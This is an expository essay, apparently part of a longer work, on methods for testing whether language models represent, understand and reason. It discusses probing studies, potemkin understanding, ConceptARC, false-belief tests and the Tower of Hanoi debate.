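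The cabinet example has this problem, because a state that we describe as "the subject is plural" could equally be "the next verb should be plural". In simple present-tense sentences, plural subjects always take plural verbs, so removing or correcting the state has the same effect on "is" and "are" under both descriptions. To tell the descriptions apart, we'd need a task in which the subject's number matters but the verb's form doesn't, such as choosing between "itself" and "themselves" after "The keys to the cabinet fell by". Joshi and colleagues give a similar warning about methods that learn features from examples. If every example that changes the sentiment of a text also changes its topic, no amount of such data will reveal a feature for sentiment alone.

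The two readings of Othello-GPT's board are nearly equivalent in this sense. They agree about what is on the board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black or white" into "player or opponent" and back. The second description is better because linear probes and simple edits work with it, which is evidence about how the network stores the information.

Joshi and colleagues also complain that researchers claim more than their experiments support. They distinguish three levels of question, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and apply it to a model's refusal of harmful requests:

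| Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Researchers can decode refusal from this layer | This layer produces refusals |
| Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The edit changes refusals under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new kinds of prompt |
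| For this particular prompt, would a change have made the model refuse? | It would have done so in this run | The same change will work on other prompts |

They regard claims at the last level as largely unverifiable without controlled data, which seems too pessimistic when the claim is only about numbers. A researcher can run the same prompt through a network twice, with and without the edit, but can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same time. It is harder to know that the edit changed the concept the researcher had in mind and nothing else.

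Their warning about new prompts applies to the board-game experiments. Karvonen's success rate after his edits is an average over the positions he tested, so we can't infer from it how often the same edit would work after 60 random moves, where Balogh and Jelasity's networks did much worse.

### Models trained on ordinary text

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) asks whether models trained on ordinary text can represent the world through structural correspondences. A *structural correspondence* matches internal states with things so that the relations among the states preserve the relations among the things.

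Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations in three language models. The match between these activations and a standard map of colours was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which activations for historical events were ordered roughly by date, and others that corresponded to the locations of places.

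Williams argues that such matches are far too common to count as representation. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog wouldn't represent the asteroids. The system must also exploit the match, which means that its processing must be sensitive to the internal relations and its success must depend on how closely they match the thing represented.

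There is some evidence of sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that language models asked for Poland's capital added a vector to their activations, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" pushed the model towards "Beijing". In many cases this only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

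It is harder to establish whether a model's success depends on its match with the world, because the way people use words also mirrors the world. People write about turquoise in much the same contexts as blue, so a model might succeed by tracking how people use colour words, and its match with the colours themselves would then be a by-product.

The standard of success also depends on the model's training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A base model that keeps answering "Warsaw" is doing what pretraining selected it to do, since "Warsaw" remains the most probable continuation, but the same answer is a mistake for a model whose post-training rewarded true answers. Williams accepts that even a base model might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text.

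The closest experiment Williams discusses is by Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), who trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from two language models' activations. Pushing the activations away from a city's true location made the models much worse at naming its country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. That is evidence that the models use something like a map. But both were base models, so Williams thinks the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were as continuations, not how often they were correct. They also didn't test the rival explanation, that the activations were useful because they matched patterns of words rather than the cities' locations.

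Williams proposes using cases where a country's capital differs from the city most often mentioned with it. "Australia" may well appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". A researcher could adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word patterns instead, and see which change improves its performance more. None of the studies he discusses made that comparison.

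## Understanding: tests of whether a concept can be used

A model can represent a chessboard accurately and still report a fork where there isn't one, so evidence of representation isn't enough to show that the model understands forks. Researchers who study understanding mostly test what a system can do with a concept.

### Three accounts of understanding

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and their main accounts call for different tests.

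On one account, understanding a concept means being able to apply it. Someone who understands forks in chess can spot them in unfamiliar positions, set them up and avoid them. A test must then cover many varied uses, because a single correct use could come from luck or memory.

On another account, understanding means grasping connections. In chess, a fork wins material because the opponent can move only one piece per turn, so someone who grasps this should see that forks would be much weaker if the opponent had two moves in a row. A tester can change one fact like this and check whether the judgements that depend on it change while the others stay the same.

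On a third account, understanding why something is so means having a correct explanation of it. Asking for the explanation doesn't test this well, because chess books explain forks, and a student or a language model can repeat what they say. A better test uses a case that no book explains and checks whether the answer fits the explanation.

The working definition of understanding combines the first two accounts. It doesn't require the ability to explain a concept, since people often use concepts well without being able to explain them, as native speakers do with grammar. Some researchers also want to know what mechanism produces the answers, but behavioural tests give only indirect evidence of this.

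In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the dispute over whether language models understand. They took seriously the possibility that these models have a kind of understanding unlike ours, and doubted that tests designed for people would measure it. The models they discussed are long out of date, but testers still use exams designed for people.

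### Clever Hans and the control experiment

Psychologists faced a similar problem in 1904, when a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for doing arithmetic, reading clocks and identifying composers by tapping a hoof. People suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could also answer when the trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine.

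The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found out how Hans got his answers in 1907, by changing things that wouldn't matter to a horse that could count. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed slightly, and he noticed these changes even when Pfungst tried to suppress them. Testing Hans without his trainer had ruled out a hoax by the trainer, but not signals that every questioner gave without knowing it.

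Mitchell retells this case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, and proposes six principles for testing cognitive capacities:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other things. A monkey that appears to smile is terrified.
2. Be sceptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
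3. Vary the test items to find out whether success is robust and generalises.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a good score.
5. Distinguish performance from competence. Piaget thought that young infants don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for them, but they may just forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements.
6. Analyse the failures, and take negative results seriously.

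Another of Mitchell's examples shows that controls can be disputed too. In 2007 researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill over one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the preference disappeared. One of the original researchers answered with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks such exchanges are too rare in AI research.

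### Potemkin understanding

Exams for people contain only a few of the questions one could ask about a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and when writing one, so one question is enough to expose the error.

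They make this precise by treating an *interpretation* of a concept as a function $f$ that sorts strings of text into valid (1) and invalid (0) uses. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings $S$ for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

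So a person who gets the keystone right must have the right interpretation. This may not be true of a language model, because its interpretation may not be in $F_h$. If a model gets the keystone right but misuses the concept elsewhere, it has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled the gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

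To measure how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as the haiku, nine came from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts that they had defined correctly:

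- In *classification*, the model had to decide whether an example was an instance of the concept. The examples included recent competition poems, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled for biases.
- In *generation*, it had to write an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and containing the word "gravity".
- In *editing*, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

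| Test | Published "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% | 24–33% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% | 23–62% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 29–52% |

The first two columns differ for classification because the researchers doubled its error rate, so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. The doubling does make the classification rate easy to misread, but the critique also halves the rates for generation and editing, which were never doubled, and so understates those failures.

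Its better objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. They assume that anyone who can define a haiku can recognise and write one, but students often memorise definitions without being able to use them. The researchers answer with examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but selected examples can't show how often people would fail. It would be better to give the same tasks to people who can define the concepts correctly.

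To check whether a single definition was too little evidence, the researchers also required several correct classifications before counting a concept as understood. The models then did only modestly better on further questions.

Some failures may also have little to do with the concepts. Averaged over the seven models, the error rate in generation was about 71% for game theory, 40% for literary techniques and 16% for psychological biases. The game theory tasks included building a 3×3 payoff table with exactly four Pareto optimal outcomes, which would be hard for many people who can define Pareto optimality. Gemini 2.0 failed all nine game theory generation tasks but misclassified only 18% of the game theory examples.

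One condition seems impossible to meet because it requires a symmetric game in which no number appears twice, counting both players' payoffs. In a symmetric game, each player gets what the other would get if they swapped actions, so every payoff appears at least twice. This condition could have affected at most seven of the 63 game theory responses, so it doesn't explain the overall result.

The psychological labels are open to dispute for a different reason. Three psychologists judged whether, for example, a Reddit user was catastrophising, and their majority view counted as the correct answer. A model that gave a different answer might still understand the concept.

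A further experiment did not rely on outside labels. Each model wrote an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether the result was an instance. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in about 2%. This is evidence that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grasp the concepts inconsistently, rather than in an unusual but stable way. The low figures for the reasoning models make it risky to generalise from GPT-4o to its successors.

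In another automated test, each model answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If it got the question right, it wrote related questions, produced right and deliberately wrong answers to them, and graded those answers. In 31% of cases, the grade didn't match whether the model had meant the answer to be right or wrong. The researchers again doubled this figure, to 0.62. They call the result a lower bound because a model may also approve its own mistakes, but the doubled figure isn't a lower bound on the share of wrong answers. Grading may also involve difficulties of its own, since o3-mini almost never contradicted itself in the previous test but had a rate of 0.66 in this one.

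Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that such high rates invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. Their results are a good reason to distrust a correct definition or a single correct answer as evidence of understanding, but a long exam that requires many different applications of each concept is less vulnerable to this problem. The models also classified about 72% of examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On the ability account, that is evidence of partial and unreliable understanding.

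### ConceptARC: the right answer for the wrong reason

In the potemkin tests, models gave good explanations and then failed to apply them. A model can also give the right answer with a bad explanation. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

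The researchers asked three reasoning models from 2025 for both the finished grid and the rule in words. They gave the puzzles as images and as text in which an arbitrary digit stood for each colour. For comparison, they used data from an earlier study in which people saw images, drew the finished grid with an editing tool, and described the rule for the puzzles they solved.

The team then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and incorrect rules. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a human participant described it that way. Claude Sonnet 4 also gave the right answer, but its rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule happens to fit the examples, but it doesn't depend on position and could fail if the colours had different digits.

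When the models solved a puzzle in text form with Python tools available, o3 gave the intended rule 73% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72% and Claude 80%. For people the figure was 91%, excluding the 19% of human rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those people had the intended rule in mind, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the size of the gap uncertain.

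To compare a model's accuracy with its grasp of the rules, we also need to count the tasks where it gave the intended rule but the wrong grid. The text figures below for intended rules follow from the percentages that Beger and colleagues published.

| Model, with Python tools | Correct grids, text | Intended rules, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
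| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were presented as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, because the digits allowed shortcuts that led to correct grids. Claude also used shortcuts, but it gave the intended rule for 30% of the puzzles it got wrong, so its accuracy was almost equal to how often it found the intended rule. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text can overestimate competence, which is right for two of the three models.

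With images, accuracy understates all three because the models often got the size of the grid wrong, misplaced objects or confused colours. About half of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's contained a visual error of this kind. A model that writes "remove the top and bottom objects" but then draws a grid of the wrong size has still found the rule.

All this assumes that the rule a model states is related to how it found the answer. Stated rules matched the finished grids in more than 90% of cases, including incorrect grids. The rules are therefore informative, but they could also match if the model found the grid in some other way and described it afterwards.

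People solved 73% of the puzzles, far more than any model given images and slightly fewer than o3 given text. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they saw rows of digits. Beger and colleagues accept this, and say they are questioning whether high scores on text show humanlike abstraction. In a preliminary test on similar puzzles, they found that replacing the digits with other symbols lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to older models.

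A model that gives an unintended rule may still have the concept. Across the four settings in which o3 received text, it gave the intended rule at least once for 86% of the puzzles, far more than the 57% in the table. On 48 puzzles repeated three times, each model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. So o3 can often find the intended concept but doesn't reliably choose it over a shortcut. This is a weakness on the ability account, and it makes it harder to predict what the model will do with a new puzzle.

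### False beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what others believe, want and intend. *CogToM* (2026), a collection of such tests, distinguishes false beliefs about an object's location, as in the Sally-Anne test, from false beliefs about content. In a typical content task, someone finds a closed bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and the question is what she thinks is inside.

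*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early results. Michal Kosinski had an assistant, who didn't know the hypothesis, write 40 new tasks so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children. But Tomer Ullman found that small changes to such tasks could make GPT-3.5 fail. When he made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn inside, the model still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate.

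Most adults would presumably notice that the bag is transparent, although a careless reader might not. The error is good evidence that GPT-3.5 was matching the story to a familiar pattern instead of working out what the person could see. On the connections account this is a serious failure, because a change in what someone sees should change what we think they believe. GPT-3.5 is old, but according to van Duijn and colleagues, the best models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests and still fail easily when the tests are changed in simple ways.

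Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, built the control into the test. Their 192 passages follow the Sally-Anne story, with someone moving an object from, say, a box to a basket, but in half of them the person who put it in the box sees the move. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two places:

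$$\text{log odds} = \ln P(\text{box}) - \ln P(\text{basket})$$

If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.3 and "basket" 0.1, the natural log of their ratio is about 1.1. This value should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it, so a model that always assumes John has a false belief would get half the passages wrong.

Of 41 open models, 14 were sensitive to whether the person had seen the move. The best model got 74.5% of the passages right and the average was 56.4%, not much better than guessing. People got 82.7% right. Scores rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, but the main experiment covered only models up to about 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the best current models would score. Because people make errors too, a few failures don't show that a model lacks the concept.

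People and models were also more likely to attribute a false belief when the final sentence began with "John thinks" than when it began with "John looks in the". The effect in people was within the range found across the models, so patterns in language could be enough to explain it. But the effect of what John had seen was larger in people than in any of the models, so the patterns these models had learned from text account for only part of what people do.

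Researchers have also looked inside models for representations of characters' beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which probes on two small models separately decoded what a character believed and what was true. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' answers, including on kinds of task the probes hadn't been trained on. This is evidence that the models used some record of the character's beliefs, but a model could still fail to update that record when the bag becomes transparent.

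Games test whether a model can use its predictions about someone else. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played an "employee" who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an algorithm that adapted to the player acted as the "employer" and chose whether to inspect. GPT-5's average payoff didn't differ significantly from people's. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adapted to each opponent and did better than people. But the people had only three seconds for each move, so a slower game would be a fairer comparison.

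A model may succeed in these games without predicting its opponent's choices well. The older models all earned more when the researchers told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, but DeepSeek's were no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse. Players who changed their choices more often also tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped some models mainly by making them less repetitive.

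## Reasoning: altered and harder problems

A player who works out what an opponent will do next is reasoning in some sense, but philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how strictly to define reasoning. Their accounts range from very strict to quite permissive, and different accounts require different tests.

### What counts as reasoning

The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that someone infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to justify it. This *taking condition* makes reasoning something a whole person does with her beliefs. Millière and Buckner point out that, on this condition, language models can't reason if they have no beliefs. A test would have to show that a model treats one claim as a reason for another. A tester could withdraw a premise and check whether the model gives up the conclusion, but a model might do that without appreciating why it should.

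Many philosophers think this account is too strict, because it rules out unconscious reasoning and reasoning by animals. Nicholas Shea focuses instead on the kind of computation. A *content-specific* computation works only for particular inputs, as when a model has learned to follow "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Other computations apply the same procedure whatever the subject. For example, we can conclude B from "if A then B" and "A", whether A is about rain or tax. The natural test is to change the content, keep the form and see whether the answers stay right. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also require the internal states to have parts arranged as in a sentence and the rule to be a logical one, but a system's answers alone provide little evidence about either requirement.

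Buckner's own account sets a lower bound for reasoning that includes animals without language. It allows reasoning by similarity, over something like a mental map, and by rules of thumb that work only in the right surroundings. To meet this bound, a model's processing must follow the structure of a problem in a way that generalises, rather than retrieve stored answers. A test needs unfamiliar cases, but a model can make many mistakes and still pass.

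Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search that adapts to its intermediate results, and they care more about the length of the process than its content. Their account requires problems that take different numbers of steps, and a record of those steps. They also want to exclude questions that a model can answer by association. In one such question, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the model has to choose where he might go from five options. It can pick "populated areas" just because the phrase is associated with "people".

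The working definition of reasoning, as a series of dependent steps that generalise beyond the content of a particular problem, is closest to Shea's account. This definition suggests testing models by changing the content of problems they can already solve and by lengthening the chain of steps.

### Altering a familiar problem

As in a reworded Sally-Anne test, the tester alters a problem without changing the method for solving it, so a model that has the method should do about as well as before. The comparison is fair only if the change doesn't make the problem harder in some other way, so it helps to give both versions to people too.

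In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions, into templates whose names and numbers a program could change. Models' accuracy held up fairly well when the names changed but was worse when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. That is a serious mistake, though a schoolchild might make it too, since the numbers in school exercises usually matter.

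Experiments with letter-string puzzles did compare AI models with people. In one such puzzle, abcd changes to abce, and the task is to change ijkl in the same way. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 did at least as well as people on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then used made-up alphabets, which they gave in the prompt. If m and t swap places, the letter after l is t, so the answer is ijkt instead of ijkm. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, but the GPT models, including GPT-4, did much worse.

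Webb and colleagues replied that a strange alphabet also requires the solver to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were bad at. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did. This result suggests that GPT-4 had recognised the relation between the strings and needed help to apply it. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles without that help, as the people in the experiment did.

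Developers have since replaced all these models. In 2026 Millière and Buckner cited evidence that the best models solve competition-level mathematics problems and match people on several analogy tests. They added that the same models can still fail on variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The closest recent counterpart to the changed alphabets is the preliminary ConceptARC-style test, in which GPT-5.2 did worse when other symbols replaced the digits. Unfamiliar notation therefore still causes trouble, but we can't infer from that result how GPT-5.2 would do on the letter strings.

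### Logic problems with adjustable parts

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, wrote programs that generate new logic problems and vary one feature at a time. Here is a small example of the kind:

- If Ann comes, Ben comes.
- If Ben comes, Ann stays away.
- If Ann stays away, Cal comes.
- If Cal comes, Ann comes.

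Ann can neither come nor stay away, so no guest list satisfies all four statements. The model has to say whether the statements can all be true together and, if they can, give an arrangement that makes them true. To find a contradiction, it must follow a chain of implications from a claim to its opposite and back again. The researchers can make that chain as long as they like.

These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on contradictory problems of this kind and on one family of consistent problems:

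| Statements | Contradictory: right verdict | Consistent: right verdict | Consistent: valid arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 56.7% | 100% | 83.3% |
| 75 | 45.0% | 100% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 100% | 53.3% |

The verdicts in the third column are all correct, but with 100 statements the model could support barely half of them with a valid arrangement. Llama 3.3 70B was also right about every consistent problem of that length in this family, but gave a valid arrangement for only 1.7% of them. It tended to call every problem consistent, and did so for 88.3% of the contradictory ones. A valid arrangement is much better evidence of reasoning than a correct verdict because it is very hard to guess. It is also a strict standard, since one mistake makes the whole arrangement invalid.

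The researchers then changed how the problems were worded or ordered but kept the logic the same. Switching between fixed sentence patterns, such as ones about guests at a party or people on two teams, made little difference. Shuffling the statements changed accuracy, sometimes raising it. Rewriting each statement as a short passage of spy, heist or detective fiction lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

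On Shea's account, order and wording shouldn't matter to the rule, but they do affect how hard it is to find the statements it applies to. The models could recover the plain statements from the stories when asked, so at least part of the drop comes from not extracting the logic before solving the problem. That is a weakness in solving problems from ordinary text, but it isn't good evidence that the models lack a general procedure for the plain version.

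### Errors that people also make

People's reasoning depends on content too. Many accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because they believe the conclusion, although the same form would prove that cats are flowers. In the *Wason selection task*, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18 and the cards show drinks and ages.

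Psychologists call these differences *content effects*. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found similar effects in language models on syllogisms, the Wason task and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. The models were more accurate when the logical answer was also believable. They were also less confident on the problems that took people longer.

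People can reason even though content affects how well they do it, so the models' similar errors don't show that they can't reason. But sharing an error with people isn't evidence that a model reasons as they do. Shea explains the human error by proposing that people can apply general rules and also make associations, and that the associations sometimes interfere. We have separate evidence that people can apply the rules, since they can learn some logic and use it on nonsense words. A model might make the same errors using associations alone. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists training text among the sources of such biases, because people with those biases wrote it.

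Models don't share all their errors with people. Song and colleagues mention experiments in which earlier information disrupted models' recall of later updates far more than it disrupts people's. Researchers who excuse a model's mistake because people make it too should check that people do make it, and about as often. A better test of whether a model applies general rules uses problems where beliefs can't help, such as syllogisms about made-up things like wugs and fips.

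Recent reasoning models sometimes show the opposite tendency. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested models on 10 patterns of inference, with 20 examples each. Some of these patterns are valid in classical logic but absurd in conversation, such as inferring from "2 + 2 isn't 5" that "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside". The four open reasoning models tested nearly always accepted such conclusions. Related models without reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgement when asked to work step by step. Even when told to rely on plausibility and common sense, two of the reasoning models followed formal logic about as often as everyday judgement when these conflicted.

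Ozeki and colleagues regard this as a limitation, and it may well be one for a chatbot that advises ordinary users. But it also counts as some evidence of reasoning in Shea's sense, because the models applied a rule even where its result sounds ridiculous. The evidence is weaker because logic textbooks discuss this pattern under the name *vacuous truth*, and the models may have recognised it.

### The Tower of Hanoi

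In the Tower of Hanoi, discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $N$ discs, you first move the top $N-1$ out of the way, then move the largest, then put the others back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of $2^N - 1$. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

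Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as or better than the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better at medium difficulty, and on hard puzzles both scored close to zero. Claude's reasoning version was nearly perfect with five discs but began to fail badly at around eight. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

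The researchers then put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, but the models did no better. They concluded that the models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning, and newspapers reported the paper as a warning about AI reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that the models had reached the limit on answer length. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 discs take roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, while the limit was 64,000. The models therefore couldn't have listed all the moves for the largest puzzles, and the revised version of Shojaee and colleagues' paper omits puzzles with more than 12 discs. But eight discs take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop.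 One had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early can't explain most of the failures, because a model that stops early hasn't made a wrong move.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the programs were correct, though there were few trials. This is good evidence that the models had the general procedure available in some form. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who can run integration software may still be unable to integrate by hand. Both points seem right. A remembered program is poor evidence that a model could devise the procedure, but it is hard to blame the collapse on not knowing the procedure when the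 model can write the program.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided the length limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four discs onwards, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution. The length of a single answer therefore doesn't fully explain the failures.

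### Small errors over many moves

Suppose a model knows the procedure perfectly and makes each move correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of solving $N$ discs without a mistake is

$$p^{\,2^N - 1}$$

A system can have a complete procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and still usually fail on larger puzzles because it occasionally makes a wrong move. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it solves the ten-disc puzzle about 36% of the time and the twelve-disc puzzle less than 2% of the time.

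However, this simple version doesn't fit Claude's results. A model that is 99.9% reliable on each move would solve five-disc puzzles 97% of the time, which matches "nearly perfect", but it would also solve eight-disc puzzles 77% of the time, and Claude's accuracy was far lower. DeepSeek-R1's results fit better. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, which would imply about 3% with nine discs, and its accuracy did collapse there.

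Claude got past move 100 with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve, even though the first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disc solution are exactly the ten-disc solution. If the chance of an error were the same at every move, the first mistake should have come at about the same point in both puzzles, so something about the larger puzzle made the same moves less reliable.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of why accuracy can fall so steeply. They also find that a constant, independent error rate fits badly. On their account, attention is slightly imprecise, the imprecision builds up over a long text full of similar tokens, and the model writes a wrong token when the total passes a threshold. If there are two directions in which an error can plausibly go, their formula for accuracy simplifies to

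$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $c$ is the length of the task and $r$ is a noise level. The last column of the table takes $c$ as the number of moves and sets $r$ so that the model solves five discs 97% of the time. It illustrates the shape of the curve and isn't fitted to any model's results.

| Discs | Moves | 99.9% reliable at every move | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 97% |
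| 6 | 63 | 94% | 57% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 19% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 0.02% |

So a model could go from succeeding almost always at five discs to failing almost always at eight without losing the procedure. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. It fitted most of the results well, but deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. A good fit doesn't prove that imprecise attention is the cause, since another mechanism could produce a similar curve.

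Shojaee and colleagues had tested a related objection, that the models fail because they pick each token partly at random. When they set DeepSeek-R1 to always choose its most probable token, it collapsed slightly earlier. This rules out random token choice as the cause, but not errors in the computation that produces the probabilities.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated *planning* (deciding on the steps) from *execution* (carrying them out). They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word in a list, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, a task that requires no planning. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of those tested without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

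The models also became less accurate as they went along. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes those turns contained, the more the model made afterwards. Reasoning models didn't have this problem, so it probably doesn't explain Claude's collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. They could also carry out many more steps. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 in one answer before its success rate fell below 50%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would mean about one mistake in 3,000 steps.

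Sinha and colleagues conclude that models fail on long tasks because they make errors in execution, and that people have mistaken these failures for an inability to reason. The finding that models did no better when given the procedure supports this view, because instructions shouldn't help a model that already knows what to do. Shojaee and colleagues take the same finding as evidence that the models can't reliably follow logical steps.

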